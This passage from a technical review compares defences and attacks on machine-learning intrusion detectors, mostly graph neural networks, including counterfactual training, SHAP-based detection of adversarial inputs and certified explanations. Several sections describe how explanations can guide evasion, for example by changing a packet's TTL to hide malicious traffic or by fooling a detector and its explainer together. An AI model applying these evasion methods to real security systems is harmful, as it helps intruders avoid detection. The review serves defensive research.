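A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different decision. Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues (2026), in *From Hardening to Understanding*, compared adversarial training with adding counterfactuals to the training data. Their intrusion detector was an ordinary three-layer network, not a GNN. For each record $x$, they searched for the valid record $\hat x$ that changes the detector's prediction with the smallest $\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_1$. They then added $\hat x$, with the original label of $x$, to the training data for a new detector.

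Training on counterfactuals is very close to adversarial training, because a small, valid change that flips the prediction but not the true label is an evasion attack. In *ATEX-CF*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the same connection for GNNs and build counterfactuals from edges found by attack methods, though they do not change features. In Al-Essa and colleagues' comparison, the main differences are that counterfactuals must obey the rules of the data and that the change can be the smallest that flips the prediction. FGSM and PGD moved features by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not that changed the decision.

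Counterfactuals helped most with rare attacks. On NSL-KDD, an old benchmark, they raised F1 from 0.22 to 0.31 for attempts to gain access from outside and from 0.12 to 0.17 for attempts to gain administrator rights. On CICIDS17, they gave the best F1 for port scans, at 0.87, while training with FGSM gave the best F1 for one kind of password guessing, at 0.97. The detector without added data did best on one slow denial-of-service attack.

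Al-Essa and colleagues report these scores only for ordinary test data, not for data under attack, so the comparison does not show which method makes evasion harder. It also does not control for the amount of training data. Adversarial training doubled the training set, while counterfactuals added fewer records but proportionally more from the rare classes. Repeating the rare records might have produced some of the same gain. The results come from a single random seed.

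Counterfactual training changed which features the detector relied on, and this could even help an intruder. After the training on CICIDS17, the most important features included average packet size and variation in packet length. An intruder can change both by padding packets, although Al-Essa and colleagues regard them as harder to manipulate than the features these replaced.

### Securing nodes and dropping features

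An operator could also use the ranking to decide which sensors or accounts to protect from tampering. In the earlier example with two layers of averaging, the attacker had to control 60 per cent of the influence on the target. Securing three of the ten nodes, the target and two of its three neighbours, leaves the attacker with only 50 per cent. If 100 nodes have equal influence, the operator has to secure 41. Securing nodes is therefore practical only when influence is concentrated, as it seemed to be in GDN on the air-quality sensors. No one appears to have tested this defence with an explainer, but BETA used one to choose which sensors to attack.

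Ranking features by importance is not enough, because an important feature may be impossible to fake. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) scores each feature by how easily an intruder can manipulate it. The method uses neither an explainer nor a graph. About 35 per cent of the features in two intrusion datasets were highly manipulable, including a flow's duration and start time, while the destination address and type of service are hard to change. A developer can then leave out the manipulable features.

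Using fewer features can also make evasion easier, according to *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020). Suppose a detector raises an alarm when more than half of ten warning signs are present, and a fraudulent account shows all ten. The fraudster has to hide five. If the developer keeps only the four most accurate signs, hiding two is enough. But if six of the ten signs take no effort to hide, neither does evading the original detector. Keeping only the other four would force the fraudster to hide two signs that do take effort. The choice of features should therefore depend on how hard they are to manipulate as well as on their importance.

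### Flagging unusual explanations

A disguised input may look ordinary but get its score for unusual reasons. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, use this to detect attacks on a feedforward network rather than a GNN. They compute SHAP values for unaltered traffic from 105 devices and train an autoencoder to reconstruct them. If the autoencoder reconstructs a new flow's SHAP values poorly, they treat the flow as adversarial. They report that this detected FGSM, PGD and a third gradient-based attack significantly better than an existing method.

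The autoencoder learns only from malicious flows. A successful disguise makes the detector classify a flow as benign, so the operator has to use the autoencoder to check flows classified as benign. Ordinary benign flows also have explanations unlike those of malicious flows, so the autoencoder might flag many of them.

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, measured how far SHAP values shift under attack. They tested two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process flows in sequence and do not use a graph. FGSM with changes of 0.1 standard deviations reduced accuracy from 96 per cent to 61 per cent for the LSTM and 51 per cent for the GRU. On 2,000 samples, a rule that used the shift in SHAP values to detect attacks had an AUC of 0.70 for the LSTM and 0.73 for the GRU. A learned rule reached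 0.88 and 0.87, but on only 100 samples.

These figures provide little evidence about whether the method could catch an attack in practice. Maseno and colleagues compute the shift by comparing the altered input with its unaltered version, which an operator does not have. They also define a positive case as one in which the attack changed the decision, so anyone who had both versions could identify the positive cases by comparing the two decisions, without SHAP.

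The tests on GNNs concern edges. *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* used GNNExplainer to look for edges that Nettack had added to citation networks. *GISExplainer* (2024) also removed suspicious edges from the explanation. In a test on ten target nodes chosen from three citation networks, this improved the GNN's performance after two structural attacks. Like graph cleaning, both methods look for added edges, so neither result applies to feature attacks.

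AEDGNN, the detector in *On adversarial attack detection in intrusion detection system with graph neural network*, uses a GNN to detect evasion attempts but does not use an explainer. It combines E-GraphSAGE with deep graph infomax, which trains without labels by maximising the information shared between the representation of each part of the graph and a summary of the whole. The large gains mentioned earlier are over classic models, not an adversarially trained GNN.

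The training method alone probably does not explain those gains, because Anomal-E has the same design and failed under attack when Yan and colleagues tested it on the same dataset. The two tests may have used very different attacks, so AEDGNN still needs a test against PGD with full access to the model.

### The same rankings help attackers

*Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) compares explainers by how much damage they help an attacker do. The detector was LineGraphSAGE. Each explainer scored the flows in the network, and the attacker selected the benign flows among the top-scoring 10 per cent. Each compromised machine then opened between 1 and 20 extra connections that copied those flows. The attack is structural, but the explainer affects only which flows, and so which features, the attacker copies.

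The table gives the average share of previously detected malicious flows that the attack hid.

| How the attacker ranked benign flows | CTU-13 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.296 | 0.126 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.422 | 0.195 |
| Plain gradients | 0.347 | 0.107 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.273 | 0.119 |
| GraphMask, which learns which edges it can drop | 0.272 | 0.166 |

Attacks guided by integrated gradients beat random choice for all 13 botnets and attack types. Recall on the Murlo botnet fell from 96 per cent to an average of 10 per cent, compared with 32 per cent under random choice. GNNExplainer was slightly worse than random choice on both datasets, so access to an explanation does not always help an attacker.

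Galli and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients give the most accurate explanations. Their test does not quite show that, because an explainer could correctly identify why the detector flagged a flow without identifying which benign flows would best hide it.

*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, though for a convolutional network rather than a GNN. The detector reads six header fields from each of the first ten packets of a connection. For malicious traffic, SHAP ranked the fourth packet's time-to-live value (TTL) highest. TTL limits how many routers a packet may pass through. Changing only this value hid 94 per cent of 100 malicious connections that had not been used to compute the ranking. Random changes hid 54 per cent of the original 100.

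The random attack had up to three attempts per connection, each on a different field. If the attempts succeed independently, a single one works about 23 per cent of the time, so the ranking helps more than it appears to from the two headline figures. The changes were not small, though, since the attacker could move a field anywhere in its valid range and the TTL had to rise well above 128.

The dataset also made this detector unusually easy to fool. Most benign connections, but no malicious ones, had a TTL of 128 in the fourth packet, which probably reflects how the testbed's machines were set up rather than how intrusions work. A GNN that averages over many flows would dilute a change to one flow, so the 94 per cent figure is not an estimate for such a detector.

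Keeping explanations secret would give only limited protection, because an attacker can run an explainer on a surrogate model, as BETA did.

### Why explanations are fragile

An explanation can change completely while the decision stays the same. Suppose a GNN takes the maximum over two neighbours, whose values are 0.80 and 0.79. The gradient assigns all the importance to the first neighbour. Raising the second value to 0.81 increases the score by only 0.01 but shifts all the importance to the second neighbour.

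Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, used this weakness to attack GNN explanations. Their attack changes a few edges to make the explanation as different as possible while keeping the prediction the same. They designed it against PGExplainer, which learns to predict edge masks and had been the most stable explainer in an earlier comparison. The same changes also misled GNNExplainer and two other methods. This attacker knew both the model and the explainer, but the attacker in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) misled explainers while knowing much less. Changes made to mislead one explainer in that study also misled others.

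A defence that inspects explanations has to withstand an attacker who fools the detector and the explainer together. *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* presents such an attack for edges. An attacker could do the same with features by adding a term to the PGD loss that keeps the SHAP values close to normal. Maseno and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the explanations.

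Adversarial training may have to come before explanation-based defences. *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training* (2021) trained GNNs on perturbed node features to make their explanations more reliable. A model whose output curves less near each input should also have more stable gradients.

### What XGNNCert guarantees

XGNNCert, from Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, gives a proof for explanations similar to a robustness certificate for decisions. It works by voting:

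1. A hash function assigns every possible edge to one of $T$ groups, usually 70.
2. Each group's real edges form a subgraph. XGNNCert then adds all possible edges, real or not, from about 30 per cent of the other groups. These additions do not depend on the real graph, so an attacker cannot alter them.
3. The GNN classifies every subgraph, and the majority decides the label. The explainer then ranks the edges in the subgraphs that agree with the majority, and another vote picks the top $k$ edges.

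Changing one edge affects at most one subgraph, so the decision stays the same as long as too few edges change to overturn the majority, as in *AGNNCert*. A similar counting argument guarantees that at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ edges stay in the explanation. On one synthetic dataset, at least two of the five correct edges were guaranteed to remain after an average of 6.2 arbitrary edge changes.

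An actual attack that changed two edges per graph altered 0 to 7 per cent of the explanation under the newer defence, compared with 48 to 84 per cent under an earlier one. The newer defence needs about $T$ times as much computation and gives somewhat less accurate explanations on most datasets.

The guarantee does not cover feature changes. Every subgraph contains all the nodes with their features, so altering one account's features could change all 70 votes. Li, Pang and colleagues also tested the method only on classifying whole graphs, which were much smaller than a payment network. If it were applied directly to a graph of 188,000 accounts, each subgraph would include about five billion added edges.

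### Comparison with plain adversarial training

No published study seems to compare explanation-guided hardening with plain adversarial training on the same GNN, with the same amount of compute and under feature attacks. The comparison by Al-Essa and colleagues is closest in design, but it does not use a GNN or report scores under attack. The traffic study does both, but its fixed rankings came from the graph rather than from an explainer, and they did worse than random choice.

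The advantage may also be small. PGD computes the gradient at every step, so plain adversarial training already targets the features to which the current model is most sensitive. A ranking computed once becomes outdated as training changes the weights. Recomputing it every epoch using integrated gradients with 50 points along the path would add 50 forward-backward passes to the 11 that an epoch with ten PGD steps takes. Those 61 passes would be enough to run PGD for 60 steps instead. Sampled Shapley values require far more computation. With 50 features and 100 samples per feature, explaining one account takes 10,000 runs of the detector.

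Simple training can also work well without any ranking, at least against structural attacks. Galli and colleagues found in 2026 that training E-GraphSAGE on mild changes also protected it from more severe ones.

A fair test would train three versions of the same GNN with equal computing time, one on perturbations of the features the explainer ranks highest, one on perturbations of random features, and one on perturbations of all features. The attacker would also need to be able to change low-ranked features, since a detector hardened only on the top-ranked ones may become easier to evade through the rest.

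Explanations look more useful for finding faults before deployment, when a developer would need to compute the ranking only a few times. A developer who saw that one TTL value dominated the decisions could remove that field, retrain the detector and check whether it still worked. Mangiacapre and colleagues did not retrain their detector without that field. Removing the TTL alone would probably not have been enough, because changes to the TCP window size, the next most important field, also evaded the detector every time in some packets.
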